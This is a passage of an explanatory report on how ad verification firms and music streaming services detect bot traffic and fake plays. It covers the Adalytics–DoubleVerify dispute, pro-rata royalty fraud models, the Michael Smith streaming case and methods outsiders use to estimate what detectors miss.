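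Results were much worse than average on some sites. HTTP Archive's bot visited the *Washington Post* every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and IAS's tool labelled it human in 22 of those 32 months. The tool sometimes gave conflicting answers during a single visit, so a website that queries it only once could get either answer. During one visit by URLScan's bot in March 2022, the website of the Swiss newspaper *20 minuti* queried the tool 57 times and got "bot" 40 times and "human" 17 times.

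Ads sometimes reached bots that had been correctly labeled. In February 2023, IAS's tool identified URLScan's bot on a quilting blog, but the bot still received an ad for the Grand Ole Opry, a Nashville music venue. The ad's code listed a charge for IAS's own pre-bid filter.

When the Trade Desk wins an auction, it sends a message containing a scrambled list of the services on the order. Adalytics used the codes in these lists to work out which advertisers had paid for protection from bots. The unscrambled list for a US Navy recruiting ad included "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", and many other ads that reached bots had the same code.

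Adalytics made no claim in the study about how many ads reach bots overall, who was at fault or what anyone intended. It wrote that invoices and detailed logs suggested clients had paid for ads shown to declared bots. But the findings in its results section come only from public data, which can't show what an advertiser paid.

### What the companies replied

DoubleVerify (2025) published its rebuttal on April 7, 2025. Its main argument is that advertisers are not billed for ads shown to bots, because any general invalid traffic that passes the pre-bid check is removed from the billable count afterwards. It said Adalytics had ignored this step, which the industry's standards require.

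DoubleVerify also objected that Adalytics had called its study an analysis of declared bots when more than 90% of the published examples came from URLScan. URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify, "Our scanner does not announce itself, that would defeat the purpose of the tool." URLScan's default user agent is one of the most common among real people, so a filter that blocked it would block huge numbers of customers. AdExchanger, which had reported that URLScan's crawlers usually identify themselves, corrected its article.

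The company then looked up all 115 of the published examples in its own records:

| Examples | What DoubleVerify reported |
|---|---|
| 62 | No trace of its code, so it had not checked the ad |
| 10 | Too old, because it had deleted the data |
| 43 | Found in its records, and marked invalid after the ad loaded in every case |

It added that the pre-bid filter was off in all 27 examples from 2024, for instance because the ad belonged to a test campaign. It said the "charge" codes came from the buying platform, and that in at least one case the code appeared although the advertiser had neither switched on the filter nor paid for it. It also said nobody could repeat the analysis because Adalytics had not named its third bot.

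DoubleVerify said declared bots load fewer than 1% of automatically sold ads, and fewer than 0.03% when an advertiser uses its pre-bid filter, a reduction of 75% to 98% depending on the settings. In tests after the study appeared, its post-bid check caught every known bot, including HTTP Archive's. It also argued that the pre-bid filter is mainly useful against sophisticated fraud, which Adalytics did not study.

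The 43 matched cases support DoubleVerify's claim about its post-bid check, although no outsider has inspected the records. They provide no evidence that the pre-bid filter worked, because all 43 ads loaded. The 62 cases without DoubleVerify's code don't test its products. Adalytics was not necessarily wrong to include them, since it was also writing about IAS and HUMAN, but DoubleVerify says Adalytics presented them as ads from DoubleVerify's customers.

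The point about URLScan is right, but it helps DoubleVerify less than it might seem to. Catching an undeclared bot is harder than checking a list, but criminals' bots don't declare themselves either. An advertiser worried about fraud would want to know how well the pre-bid filter catches bots like URLScan's. DoubleVerify says that it blocks them "overwhelmingly" when the filter is on, without giving a rate.

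Integral Ad Science (IAS) gave a shorter reply that left more unexplained. It said that it had flagged HTTP Archive as general invalid traffic and that outsiders can't read its final decisions. It had classed URLScan's visits as general invalid, sophisticated invalid or "reduced value inventory", a label for impressions that IAS lets advertisers evaluate for themselves and may later reclassify as invalid. If some of URLScan's visits stayed in that last class, IAS never counted them as bot traffic, although they certainly came from a bot.

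IAS said its models confirm fraud only after the evidence passes a threshold, to avoid false positives. That is a reasonable policy for a bot that keeps changing its address and looks like a person. It can't explain the errors on HTTP Archive, because a visitor that announces it is a bot is almost never a customer and can be blocked with little risk. IAS may have corrected those labels later, but the website decides whether to sell the space when the page opens, so it needs the right answer then.

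### Did advertisers pay for the bots?

Most of the argument is now about billing. DoubleVerify counts the impressions an advertiser should pay for, but the buying platform sends the invoice. The advertiser keeps its money only if the platform uses that count or the advertiser claims a refund. DoubleVerify notifies customers about malicious bots so they can ask the publisher for reimbursement, according to Tushnet's (2026) summary of DoubleVerify's lawsuit against Adalytics, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*.

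The Media Rating Council cannot say how often the refunds arrive, because it audits measurement but not billing. Advertisers could compare their invoices with the verification company's counts, but Adalytics says some brands don't get logs detailed enough to do it. So Adalytics relies on client records that the public can't see to argue that advertisers paid, while DoubleVerify relies on an industry standard and its own counts to argue that they didn't. Matching a sample of invoices from a few dozen advertisers to those counts would settle much of the dispute.

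### Tuning, weak technology or overselling?

No public evidence shows that a verification company chose to let bots through for the money. There is no equivalent of Meta's revenue guardrail or its discussions of how much it would lose by banning advertisers. Verification companies charge per ad, so they gain little by missing bots. HUMAN relies on sellers for customers, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that its detector is lenient.

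There is good evidence that the technology behind IAS's publisher tool is weak, but little evidence of this for the rest. An unnamed bot detection specialist told AdExchanger that the inconsistent results over three years could only be "a detection failure", and rejected several innocent explanations. The specialist ruled out companies letting a few known bots through to train their models, because that would not take three years. Companies might also avoid blocking data centres because some real people connect through them to hide their location, but the specialist rejected this too because HTTP Archive never shares an address with such people.

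A former IAS employee told AdExchanger that the company ran its bot detection on only half of the traffic. The Media Rating Council says no service it accredits uses sampling, but it had not audited IAS's publisher tool or its pre-bid filter, so both statements could be true. If the former employee is right, IAS saved computing costs at its customers' expense, which would be the closest this record comes to showing an operator's interest weakening a detector.

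An older test suggests that the problem with IAS's technology began long before the Adalytics study. In 2016 the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought a website, paid a dealer to send bots to it and checked how verification companies classified them. He reported that IAS classified 83% of the bot visits as human. Dhar is not an ally of Adalytics. He called one of its earlier reports "a hit-piece masked as a research report".

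The strongest case is that the products did less than buyers thought. Some advertisers who told Adalytics they were spending several million dollars a year on pre-bid bot filters were surprised to find declared bots in their logs. The Trade Desk's menu described IAS's filter as working on the "URL, app, IP and user-agent level", but one buyer told AdExchanger that the Trade Desk's system had no way to include or exclude an ad by user agent. If that is correct, customers who paid for the filter on the Trade Desk had no protection against bots identifiable only by their user agent.

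DoubleVerify tells advertisers to make sure that the filter is on and to ask whether their buying platform supports it. This is good advice, but buyers might have expected not to need it. Declared bots are also the easiest part of the problem to deal with, because any website or platform can subscribe to the industry's lists and block them itself. The Arena Group does this and also uses a bot protection company, and it says it withholds ads from roughly 40% of its traffic.

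With the work divided this way, an ad can reach a bot without any one company being clearly responsible. The verification company can say it flagged the visitor, the buying platform can say it relied on a specialist, and the website can say it only filled the space. Adalytics and the Media Rating Council both concede that an outsider often can't tell which company made the mistake.

### The lawsuit and the sale of DoubleVerify

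DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in 2025 for false advertising and defamation. On April 27, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal court in Maryland dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships, but let the rest of the case go ahead. At this stage he had to assume that DoubleVerify's factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not decide who was right about the bots.

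Chuang found it plausible that the study misled readers into thinking that the pre-bid filter doesn't work and that customers pay as a result. He doubted DoubleVerify's argument that the bots could have reached customers who had not switched the filter on, because the company had not alleged that many customers leave it off. He also noted that DoubleVerify claimed in its complaint that the filter stops 99% of general invalid traffic, and so conceded that some gets through. The 99% figure is higher than the 75% to 98% in the company's rebuttal, though the two may measure different things.

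Adalytics says that it "never states or implies" that DoubleVerify's customers paid for specific ads shown to bots, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. It also argued, in its request to dismiss the case, that DoubleVerify does not dispute the study's central finding, that advertisers using these services had ads served to bots (MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*). To win on false advertising, DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the study to promote its own products. Adalytics sells a competing service and said on its website in 2025 that it releases research partly to attract clients. That is a reason to check its numbers, which others can do for two of the three sources because those bots' records are public.

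Adalytics is also developing closer ties with the companies it criticises. In September 2026 BidSwitch, which connects ad exchanges with buying platforms, began offering Adalytics' audits to the sellers on its network at no charge to them (Rijo (2026), in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*). BidSwitch earns money by passing on the ad space that the audits examine.

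Nielsen (2026), the audience measurement company, announced on November 30 that it had completed its purchase of DoubleVerify. Rijo had reported that DoubleVerify would stop publishing its accounts once the sale closed, so outsiders will no longer see quarterly changes in its fees and volumes.

### AI agents that browse for a person

The rules for invalid traffic classify each visitor as either a person or a bot. An AI agent that someone has asked to find a hotel is a bot, but it acts for a person who may be about to spend money. It might open a dozen travel sites, and each could run an ad auction.

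DoubleVerify classifies AI scrapers as general invalid traffic, and IAS does the same with bots that serve large language models. In their replies to Adalytics, neither company addressed AI agents that visit a page at a person's request.

The Media Rating Council's 2020 definitions leave room for disagreement about whether an AI agent's browsing is invalid traffic. They count traffic as invalid if it "does not represent legitimate traffic", and their examples include bots and automated browsing. But the rule against data-centre visitors exempts legitimate browsing from a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on a remote server. An agent that runs a browser in the cloud for a customer could qualify for that exemption. HUMAN defines automated browsing as software requesting pages "without user involvement", and it's unclear whether giving an agent a single instruction counts as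 involvement.

Detection depends on where the agent runs. An agent that uses a cloud browser with no visible window sends the same signals as URLScan's bot, which DoubleVerify usually catches after the ad loads. An agent that takes over the browser on its owner's laptop has the owner's user agent, internet address and login, so the detector would have to recognise it from the way it clicks and scrolls. If the detector mistakes a fast human for an agent, the publisher loses the ad revenue from a real reader.

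Whether the advertiser pays depends on how the verification company classifies the agent. If the company marks it as invalid, the advertiser should not pay, and the website earns nothing for serving a page that a person asked for. If the agent passes as human, the advertiser pays for an ad that probably nobody looked at, although the agent may have read it and could take it into account when recommending a hotel.

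Publishers have a growing interest in the second result. AdExchanger reports that some have lost 20% or 30% of their traffic and revenue to AI search, and a few as much as 90%. Advertisers will want to pay less for an agent's visit than for a person's, or nothing. A verification company that charges for each ad it measures would earn more if agents counted as an audience worth measuring. Unless the industry agrees on a definition, two verification companies could label the same visit differently, and the advertiser's bill would depend on which one it had hired.

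## Do music streaming services gain from fake plays?

Music streaming services gain less from bots than ad companies do. Almost every company that sells or checks an ad earns money when a bot loads it, but a music subscriber pays the same fee for ten songs a month as for ten thousand. The streaming service does collect the fake accounts' fees, but other artists bear nearly all the loss from the fake plays.

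### Who pays for a fake play

Most music services pay pro rata, which means they put a fixed share of their revenue into a pool and divide it in proportion to plays. Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month and play 500 tracks. It keeps 30% of the fees and shares the other $7,000 among artists, which comes to 1.4 cents a play. A fraudster uploads some tracks, opens ten accounts for $100 and has each account play the tracks 10,000 times in total. The pool grows to $7,070, but it covers 600,000 plays instead of 500,000, so each play is worth about 1.18 cents.

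| | No fraud | Ten fake accounts, pro-rata payment | Ten fake accounts, each user's fee shared separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest artists receive | $7,000 | $5,892 | $7,000 |
| Fraudster collects | $0 | $1,178 | $70 |
| Fraudster's profit after fees | $0 | $1,078 | −$30 |
| Service keeps | $3,000 | $3,030 | $3,030 |

Under pro-rata payment the honest artists lose $1,108. The fraudster takes $1,078 of that as profit, and the service gets the other $30.

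The last column shows user-centric payment, in which the service divides each subscriber's $7 only among the artists that subscriber played. A fake account can return at most $7 of its $10 fee, however often it plays the fraudster's tracks, so the scheme always loses money. This doesn't protect against stolen accounts, because a fraudster who takes over a real person's account can collect the $7 without paying the fee.

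The service's gain is often less than $30 because fraudsters prefer family plans, which cost less per person. If the ten accounts cost $3 each, the service keeps an extra $9 and the fraudster's profit rises to $1,140. Free accounts pay the service nothing, but it may play ads to them, in which case advertisers pay to reach bots. Fake listeners also add to the user count that the service reports to investors.

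A service that detects fake accounts can leave them open and ignore their plays, so it doesn't have to give up their fees at once. The honest artists then share $7,070, the service keeps its extra $30, and the fraudster loses the whole $100. The fraudster will cancel when no royalties arrive, so the service loses at most $30 a month by acting, which is a weak reason to protect fraud. But the service also has little reason to spend money looking for fraud, since it keeps its 30% whoever receives the rest.

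### How much fraud can pro-rata payment survive?

Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends pro-rata payment with a model in which each artist decides how many fake accounts to buy. The result depends on how many plays a fake account can make without the service detecting and removing them, a number Yu calls λ₀. Honesty is the best strategy for every artist, whatever the others do, if

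λ₀ ≤ λ̄ [1 + ξ / (1 − *d*)], where ξ = (δ − β) / β

Here λ̄ is the number of tracks an average real subscriber plays, *d* is the smallest artist's share of all real plays, and β is the part of each fee that goes to artists. The cost of running a fake account, δ, is measured in subscription fees, so an account that costs $15 when the fee is $10 has a δ of 1.5.

In the example, if a fake account costs nothing beyond its fee, ξ is about 0.43, and the limit for an artist with almost no real listeners is 714 plays. At 1.4 cents a play, that is how many plays an account needs to earn back its $10 fee. If fake names, payment cards and software add $5 to the cost of each account, the limit rises to 1,071. By raising these costs, stricter identity checks can deter fraud even if the detector does not improve.

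Established artists have less to gain from fake plays, because each one also lowers the value of their real plays. An artist with a fifth of all plays would need about 768 undetected plays per account to make cheating worthwhile. In Yu's model, the cheats are always the artists with the smallest audiences. That prediction covers only royalties, and a famous artist may still want fake plays to rise in the charts.

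When fake accounts can exceed the limit, some artists cheat, but the total amount of fraud stays bounded. Each extra fake play makes every play worth less, until another fake account would earn only what it costs. Yu proves that total plays can't exceed *V* times real plays, where

*V* = (λ₀ − λ̄) / (ξλ̄)

Yu calls this reassuring, but the bound can be very high. If each fake account in the example can make 10,000 undetected plays, *V* is about 44, so up to 98% of all plays could be fake.

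Only artists make choices in the model, and Yu doesn't calculate what the service earns. The table shows the service's earnings in the example when so many small artists have joined in that fake accounts just break even. It assumes that no real subscriber leaves and that a fake account costs only its $10 fee.

| Undetected plays per fake account | Fake accounts | Honest artists receive | Service keeps |
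|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| 1,000 | 667 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 10,000 | 2,167 | $500 | $9,500 |

With one fraudster, the service received less than 3% of what the honest artists lost, but with unlimited competition between fraudsters it receives the full amount, because they spend everything they take on subscriptions. No real service could reach the unlimited case in the bottom row, since musicians would withdraw their music long before that, and real fraudsters also spend money on servers and fake identities. But a service's financial interest in fraud grows as more people commit it, which a calculation based on ten fake accounts would not show.

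Yu proposes combining the two payment rules. A service could divide a proportion α of the pool by total plays and the rest user by user, and fraud would become unprofitable once α fell below about 1/*V*. In the example, a service that missed up to 1,000 fake plays per account could still divide 43% of its pool pro rata. One that missed up to 10,000 could divide only 2% that way, which is almost the same as switching to user-centric payment.

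### Minimum plays and caps

At the end of 2023, Spotify announced that a track would earn royalties only if people had played it at least 1,000 times in the past year. Money that would have gone to tracks below that threshold goes to the tracks that qualify.

Yu argues that such a minimum either does nothing or makes things worse. Cheats already have enough fake plays to pass a low minimum, and they buy just enough more to pass a slightly higher one. The extra fakes lower the value of everyone's plays, and the cheats have paid for them, so all artists end up worse off. Yu doesn't analyse much higher minimums, which could cut off musicians who depend on the income.

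The model leaves out one likely benefit of the rule. Its detector checks only how much each account plays, while real services also look for suspicious activity on each track. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) describes fraudsters who upload huge numbers of AI-generated songs and play each one only a few thousand times to avoid attention. A minimum forces them to concentrate plays on fewer tracks, where a spike is easier to see. At 1,000 plays a year the effect is probably modest, since a fraudster could pass the minimum with three plays a day.

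Deezer, a French service, applies its limit to each listener instead of each track. McEvoy reports that once a user has played 1,000 tracks, further plays earn royalties at a much lower rate. If plays above the cap earned nothing, the ten fake accounts in the example would collect $139 instead of $1,178. That is still more than the $100 they cost, but another $4 of expenses per account would make the scheme lose money. A cap of 700 would make it unprofitable even without those expenses, though it would also affect more real people who leave music on all day.

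### How much of the listening is fake?

Deezer publishes more about fake plays than most of its competitors. It began counting fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025, and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) gives their share of uploads on several dates since then. Some of the daily counts come from McEvoy, TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud* (2026) and the law firm Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

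| Date | AI-generated share of uploads | AI-generated tracks a day | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10% | | |
| April 2025 | 18% | about 20,000 | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 34% | | |
| January 2026 | about 39% | over 60,000 | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 44% | nearly 75,000 | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | over 50% | about 90,000 | about 90,000 |

On these figures people upload about as much music of their own as they did in 2025, and the AI-generated tracks come on top.

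AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer. In 2025, the company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent, depending on the month. The Next Web gives 85% for the whole year, which overstates what Deezer reported. Across the entire catalogue, about 8% of plays were fraudulent.

If AI-generated tracks had 3% of all plays and 85% of those were fake, these fake plays would be about 2.6% of all plays, or a third of the 8%. If the tracks had 1% of plays, the share would be about a tenth. So at least two-thirds of the fake plays that Deezer found went to music that it did not class as fully AI-generated.

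All of these numbers come from Deezer, which may gain from high figures, as other sellers of fraud detection may. In January 2026 it announced that it would license its software for recognising AI-generated music to other companies, after testing it with partners including Sacem, the French organisation that collects royalties for songwriters. The upload figures have some outside support, because Apple Music's executives say that more than a third of their own uploads are fully AI-generated. The 85% has no comparable support, and it depends on a second detector that classifies plays as real or fake.

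In 2023 the Centre national de la musique, a French public body, estimated that at least 1% to 3% of plays in France in 2021 were fake. The estimate counted only fraud that streaming services and distributors had caught and reported, and some of the largest services did not take part. Deezer's higher figure of 8% could reflect more fraud, a better detector or a looser definition of fraud. It also leaves out the fake plays that Deezer missed and paid for.

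Estimates of the money lost are weaker still. Morgan Hayduk, co-chief executive of Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that fraud takes at least a billion dollars a year from artists. That is about 5% of the industry's $20 billion in streaming revenue, so services would have to be paying for fakes amounting to about 5% of all plays, even after removing the ones they detect. Hayduk started from Deezer's estimate that 18% of uploads were AI-generated, but that figure is a poor guide to royalties because hardly anybody plays those tracks.

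### The Michael Smith case

The most detailed account of a streaming fraud is the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Smith, a North Carolina musician, ran bots on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music from 2017 to 2024. He bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to open accounts under invented names and chose family plans because they were cheapest. A financial company supplied him with debit cards for dozens of nonexistent employees, so that the accounts seemed to have different owners. He ran the accounts in browser tabs on rented cloud computers and disguised their locations.

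In October 2017 he emailed himself a calculation of what his bots would earn. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 tracks a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. At half a cent a play, they would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

Smith soon triggered detectors that checked individual tracks. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that places musicians' work on streaming services, warned him that one of his songs matched the pattern of streaming abuse. In October it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. That month he wrote to two associates, "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". The head of an AI music company agreed to supply him with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month and eventually provided hundreds of thousands. Smith gave the songs invented titles and artists,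 such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball". His associates got a share of the proceeds.

"If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote in May 2019. The services were therefore enforcing a limit on suspicious tracks, and he had worked out how to stay under it. By February 2024 he was boasting of 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019.

Prosecutors alleged he had taken more than $10 million. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to give up $8,091,843.64 (The Source, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8M Fake AI Artist Botting Fraud*, 2026). Prosecutors asked for nearly four years in prison, and on October 6 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month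 prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, describes this as the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme had hardly affected any artist, which is close to true for each individual artist. Spread over seven years, the $8 million from his scheme is about 0.006% of the industry's yearly streaming revenue, so a musician earning $50,000 a year from streaming would have lost around $3 a year. Such a small loss gives victims little reason to complain, so they put almost no pressure on the service to find the fraud.

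The services gained little. From about 2020 to 2023, Smith loaded $1.3 million of his royalties onto the cards that paid for the accounts. If he spent all of it on subscriptions and the services kept 30%, they made about $390,000 in total. Over the whole scheme, at least $8 million that should have gone to musicians and songwriters did not reach them.

### Did any service look away on purpose?

The Smith case is evidence of poor detection, at least at some services. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), citing the Justice Department, reports that in April 2023 his tracks had 80.9 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's. At 636 plays a day per account, that would take more than 4,000 accounts playing around the clock. Spreading the plays across thousands of songs hid them from a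 detector that looked for popular tracks, but did not disguise accounts that played nonstop.

At $3 an account, a service that kept 30% would have earned less than $4,000 a month from those accounts. Google, which owns YouTube Music, had little reason to protect so small an income, so a weak detector is a much more likely explanation than a deliberate decision.

Novaknown also writes that the services kept paying Smith for six years after the first warnings. The indictment doesn't say this. It says that in March 2019 one streaming service told a distributor it believed Smith had committed fraud. Smith then complained directly to the service that it had withheld his money. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that collects some of the royalties owed to songwriters in the United States, also stopped paying him. The indictment doesn't say what the other services knew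 or when. Smith used at least three distributors, and a warning sent to one would not automatically have reached the others.

When the rapper RBX sued Spotify in November 2025, the company told reporters that it did not benefit from artificial streams, and that only about $60,000 of the $10 million in the Smith case had come from Spotify. If Spotify's own figure is correct, its detector did far better than those of its competitors, or Smith avoided Spotify because he expected to be caught there.

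RBX's proposed class action accused Spotify of turning a "blind eye" to bots that inflated plays of the rapper Drake's music and so reduced other artists' royalties. RBX did not sue Drake. The judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 but let RBX refile, according to Paste's *Spotify bot-farming lawsuit gets dismissed by California judge* and Strong's *RBX Gets 21 Days To Refile Lawsuit Against Spotify* (2026).

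The judge dismissed RBX's second attempt in October, this time permanently. She or he found that Spotify had no legal duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct, and rejected RBX's theory that Spotify enforced its fraud rules selectively in favour of popular acts (Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*). ROMBO Magazine's *Judge Permanently Dismisses Lawsuit Accusing Spotify of Ignoring Fake Drake Streams* (2026) adds that RBX had not shown the kind of harm that a negligence claim requires, and Gil's *Desestiman demanda que acusaba a Spotify de inflar reproducciones de Drake* reports that he offered no support for the claim of selective enforcement.

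The ruling on duty does not depend on how many bots Spotify missed. It leaves artists, like the people who lost money to fake profiles on Match.com, with a loss but no claim against the operator. Spotify had at least a plausible motive for selective enforcement, because a service that offends a star risks losing music that attracts subscribers, but that is not evidence that Spotify acted on the motive.

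The most serious accusation against a streaming service is that it faked plays itself. In May 2018 the Norwegian newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* reported that Tidal, then controlled by the rapper Jay-Z, had inflated the plays of Beyoncé's *Lemonade* and Kanye West's *The Life of Pablo* by several hundred million. The newspaper had obtained a hard drive of play records and given it to researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, who concluded that somebody had manipulated the data and that a software fault was very unlikely to be the cause. Tidal denied the report and said the information had been stolen and manipulated.

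Both musicians had a stake in Tidal, and both albums were important to its attempt to win subscribers, so the company had a motive that an ordinary service lacks. A forensic analysis can find plays that no real listener would have made, but it can't show who added them, and the accusation remains unproven. If it is true, a better detector would not have helped, because the company running it also produced the fake plays.

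The evidence of deliberately lax detection is weaker for music streaming than for scam ads. Neither the Smith indictment nor the suit against Spotify has revealed anything like Meta's revenue guardrail, and the direct revenue at stake is far smaller.

### Who pays when a service acts?

Once a service has decided that plays are fake, who gets the money depends on how the service handles it. If it drops the plays before dividing the pool, honest artists receive the money. If it withholds royalties it has already allocated, it can return them to the pool or keep them, depending on its policy and contracts. A fine is new income for the service unless it pays the fine into the pool.

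When Spotify introduced its 1,000-play minimum, it also introduced fines for labels and distributors whose tracks have flagrant artificial streaming. The fine is reportedly about €10 a month for each track if more than 90% of its plays are fake. Distributors usually earn a fee or a share of royalties from the musicians who use them, so without a fine they profit from a customer like Smith until someone stops him.

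A fine per track is well suited to fraud that spreads plays across many tracks. Smith's 2017 plan would have earned him about $99,000 a month. If he had divided those plays among 10,000 tracks and a service had caught them all, the fines would have been €100,000 a month. Spreading the plays was his main way of avoiding detection, but it would also have increased his fines if he had been caught. However, a fine does nothing about tracks that the service misses.

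Honest musicians can also end up paying. A distributor that is fined can charge the artist or drop them, and it has little reason to dispute a €10 fine. At half a cent a play, a track with 1,000 plays a year earns about $5, so one month's fine would cost its owner more than two years of royalties. Venable warns that fraud indicators can be wrong. Even when the plays are fake, the artist may not be at fault, for instance if they paid for promotion without knowing that the promoter uses bots.

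Smith claimed to be such a musician. In 2019 he told the service that he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate", and complained that it had given him no proof and no chance to defend himself. He was lying, but an innocent musician could have written the same message. A streaming service, like a search engine dealing with advertisers, has a reason to withhold its evidence from guilty and innocent musicians alike.

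A service that keeps the fines it charges also has a reason to flag too many tracks rather than too few, because it earns a little from each one, including those it flags by mistake. It could remove that incentive by paying the fines into the royalty pool.

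## How can outsiders measure what a detector misses?

Deezer can't tell from its own records which fake plays its detector missed, because they look legitimate there. Any operator has the same problem. Outsiders can estimate the misses by planting abuse and seeing what happens to it, sampling what reaches the public, tracking the price of fake accounts, or running their own classifier on public data.

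### Planting abuse

A tester who plants the abuse knows for certain that each case is abuse, as Adalytics did from its records of real bots. The share of planted cases that the operator blocks directly measures its catch rate for that kind of abuse.

In November 2025, Horwitz ran a small experiment of this sort with test ads for a fake investment scheme. He recounts on The Pulitzer Prizes' website that he built a flimsy website for the invented business and used agencies in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia, which charged him a slightly higher commission for running banned ads. Opening an account cost $30 or less and took a few hours. Two of the accounts came from large Chinese agencies of the kind whose flagged ads Meta leaves up until a person reviews them. His ads began running within 20 minutes and drew well over 100 clicks in four days. In an early test without a protected agency, Meta's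 systems shut down flagged ads at once.

That contrast suggests the account mattered more than the ad. But Horwitz doesn't say how many ads the early test included or whether the wording was the same, and a handful of ads is too few to measure a catch rate. Meta's software also offered him ten AI-generated variants of his ad, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He turned them down.

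The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run a larger experiment almost every year since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which the researchers registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid ten sellers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered the order. The researchers then checked which accounts and items were still online. The table also gives the average price of one ready-made fake account.

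| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement still up after four weeks | Price of an account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 7.2 |

The two TikTok figures come from a table and a sentence that disagree. On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024, and adding Bluesky to the test this time barely changed that average. Bluesky deleted more than half of the fake accounts but none of the likes and comments they had left, so its account removals don't show that the popularity figures were as false as before.

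The researchers also bought ready-to-use fake advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. Ads from purchased accounts on five platforms got about 206,000 views for €130. The researchers then ordered fake comments on those ads for another €121. They received more than three times the number ordered on Instagram and none on TikTok.

An experiment like this tests each platform against whatever bots sellers supply for it. A platform that has driven out the crude bots faces better ones, so its score may understate how good its detector is. Sellers may also have retired some of the accounts that vanished.

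TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the results. After the researchers sent TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts and left it on the others. Testers who give an operator their whole sample therefore cannot check whether the detector improved or staff only cleaned up the examples.

### Sampling what got through

Planted cases can't show how much real abuse there is. For that, outsiders need the prevalence, the share of all served ads that are scams. Suppose reviewers pick 2,000 served ads at random and judge 60 of them to be scams. The estimate is 3%, and the 95% interval around it is

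*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If *p* is 0.03 and *n* is 2,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 3.7%. Its width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of ads, so a sample of 2,000 works as well for a billion ads as for a million.

Outsiders can calculate a catch rate from prevalence if the operator also publishes how much it blocked. Suppose it blocked 30,000 scam ads while 970,000 ads ran. At 3% prevalence, 29,100 of the ads that ran were scams, so the detector caught 30,000 out of 59,100, or about half. Across the interval for prevalence, the catch rate ranges from 45% to 58%. The operator could truthfully announce that it had stopped 30,000 scams and that 97% of its ads were honest, even though it missed about as many scams as it caught.

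The blocked figure is the weak part of this calculation because the operator decides how to count. If scammers submitted 6,000 different ads five times each, the 30,000 blocks represent only 6,000 ads, and the catch rate drops to 17%. Ads that the operator removed after showing them to people also need separate treatment, because the detector missed them while they ran.

Meta publishes its removals but not the prevalence of scams. No platform publishes prevalence, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Outsiders struggle to estimate it because each user sees different ads and nobody outside the company has a record of every time an ad was shown to sample from. They can use public ad libraries, which record ads and their approximate reach, but researchers who want every ad are limited to the UK and the EU, where large platforms publish a complete library (Fortune, 2026).

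Outsiders' estimates of what a detector misses can differ tenfold depending on whether they sample ads or impressions. Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026), in *The Scam Ad Machine*, collected 14.6 million English-language ads that Meta ran in the EU and UK over 23 days and classed 31% of them as scams, phishing or malware. Those ads accounted for less than 3% of impressions (304 million of 10.76 billion), because they averaged about 67 impressions each, compared with about 1,040 for other ads.

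Meta interprets a gap like this as proof that its systems limit the reach of scams, and it may be partly right. But scammers also have reason to run huge numbers of small, short-lived ads, because they lose little when one is taken down. The 3% is the better measure of harm to users, and it still amounts to 13 million scam impressions a day.

### What fake accounts cost

Most platforms require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone. Companies with banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes, so a fraudster can buy one for each fake account. If a platform gets better at rejecting suspicious phone numbers, sellers need better numbers and more attempts, so the price of a code should rise, and outsiders can track that price without opening any accounts.

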